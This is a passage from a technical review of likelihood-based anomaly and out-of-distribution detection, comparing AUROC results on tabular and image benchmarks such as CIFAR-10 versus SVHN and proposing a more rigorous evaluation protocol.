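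The study's formal definition of a counterintuitive failure is stricter than an AUROC below 0.5. More than a chosen share of the competitors must outperform the likelihood, and the smallest of their leads must exceed a margin. One competitor with a tiny lead is therefore enough to rule out a failure. On the yeast table, the smallest lead was 0.0002. The conclusion doesn't depend on using the smallest lead, because the largest lead of any competitor on any table was only 0.166.

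Each detector's settings were also selected for the best average AUROC over the same 47 tables, so the absolute scores are optimistic, though every detector had the same advantage.

On these tabular datasets, the plain likelihood beat the usual correction, the typicality test, on every summary measure in the study, as one would expect if few anomalies have unusually high likelihoods. A correction that seems essential on CIFAR-10 → SVHN may therefore perform worse than the plain likelihood on a typical tabular dataset.

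Lower dimension seems to be only part of the reason. When the study reduced images to fewer statistically independent components, the reversal weakened but didn't disappear.

| Likelihood AUROC | 1,024 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.998 | 0.948 |

For CelebA and SVHN, the average of the two directions rises from 0.56 to 0.71, so the model separates them better. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it falls slightly, from 0.61 to 0.58. For that pair, the likelihood has become less biased towards SVHN, but it doesn't separate the training dataset from the other one any better.

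The study's other explanation is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. It estimates the number of independent directions in which the data varies, then divides that by the number of columns or pixel values. The ratio is at most 2% for four standard image datasets but between 39% and 81% for four example tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow was not among the two best detectors, 82% had a ratio below 50%. This alone doesn't establish a link, because the tables on which the flow did well might also have low ratios.

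Artificial corruptions provide a more controlled test because the subject of each image stays the same. Bomatter and colleagues tested 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10. Both DoSE and their own method beat the likelihood on average, which supports a gain outside the standard pairs, but no method was best on every corruption. Kim and Yoon's results on 15 corruptions of MNIST digits also varied by type of corruption. Their method, which adds similarity-dependent noise, matched or beat the similarity score alone when a corruption changed the entropy of the images. The similarity score alone did better on geometric changes, which mostly leave entropy unchanged.

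### Where the two best-known pairs stand

The CIFAR-10 → SVHN benchmark is now close to solved. The linear white-noise test already reached 0.95 in 2020, and Javid and colleagues' DUO reached 0.986 in 2026 without any outside data. Doing well on this pair is therefore only weak evidence that a new method works, though a low score still suggests a problem.

The CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 pair remains an open problem. Most scores computed from a model of the inliers alone are between 0.5 and 0.62, and Schirrmeister and colleagues' comparison with a model of general images reached 0.668. The exceptions are DUO and EigenScore, at 0.876 and 0.880, but these results still need independent replication. Much recent work does not test the pair. Kim and Yoon's ten pairs do not include it, and Bomatter and colleagues' tests between datasets use only CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA.

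### An evaluation that could separate general gains from specific ones

A convincing test would keep the choice of method apart from the choice of outliers:

1. Fix the statistics, the rule for combining them, the image preprocessing and all other settings before scoring any outliers from the final test. Any tuning uses only known pairs, such as CIFAR-10 → SVHN.
2. Use pairs for the final test that played no part in designing the method. They should include similar datasets, flipped images and corruptions as well as datasets that differ in complexity.
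3. Test both directions of every pair and report both. An average near 0.5 reveals a score that mostly ignores its training set.
4. Retrain each model several times and compare the methods on the same networks. For datasets that need resizing, repeat the test with more than one method of interpolation.
5. Report the gain over the plain likelihood for every pair, along with simple baselines such as compressed length and a linear model.

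Morningstar and colleagues observed that all five training runs of DoSE beat all five runs of every competitor, and gave the probability of this happening by chance as 0.003. This is close to the 1 in 252 chance that, if two methods were identical, all five runs of a given one would beat all five runs of the other. Luck in training is therefore an unlikely explanation for DoSE's lead. But retraining doesn't change the test datasets, so these runs don't show whether DoSE would win on other pairs.

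For that question, the sample size is the number of datasets. In Kim and Yoon's experiment, the mixture's average gain over the likelihood was 0.245 across ten dataset pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.14, so the gain would be less than two standard errors from zero. But the pairs aren't independent, because they reuse six datasets, and SVHN appears in six of the ten pairs. A simple check is to leave out each dataset in turn. Without SVHN, four pairs remain, and the mixture's average gain becomes a loss of 0.04.

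Testing on more datasets would help, because the number of dataset pairs grows faster than the number of models to train. Ten datasets of the same image size give 90 ordered pairs but require only 50 trained models, at five runs per dataset.
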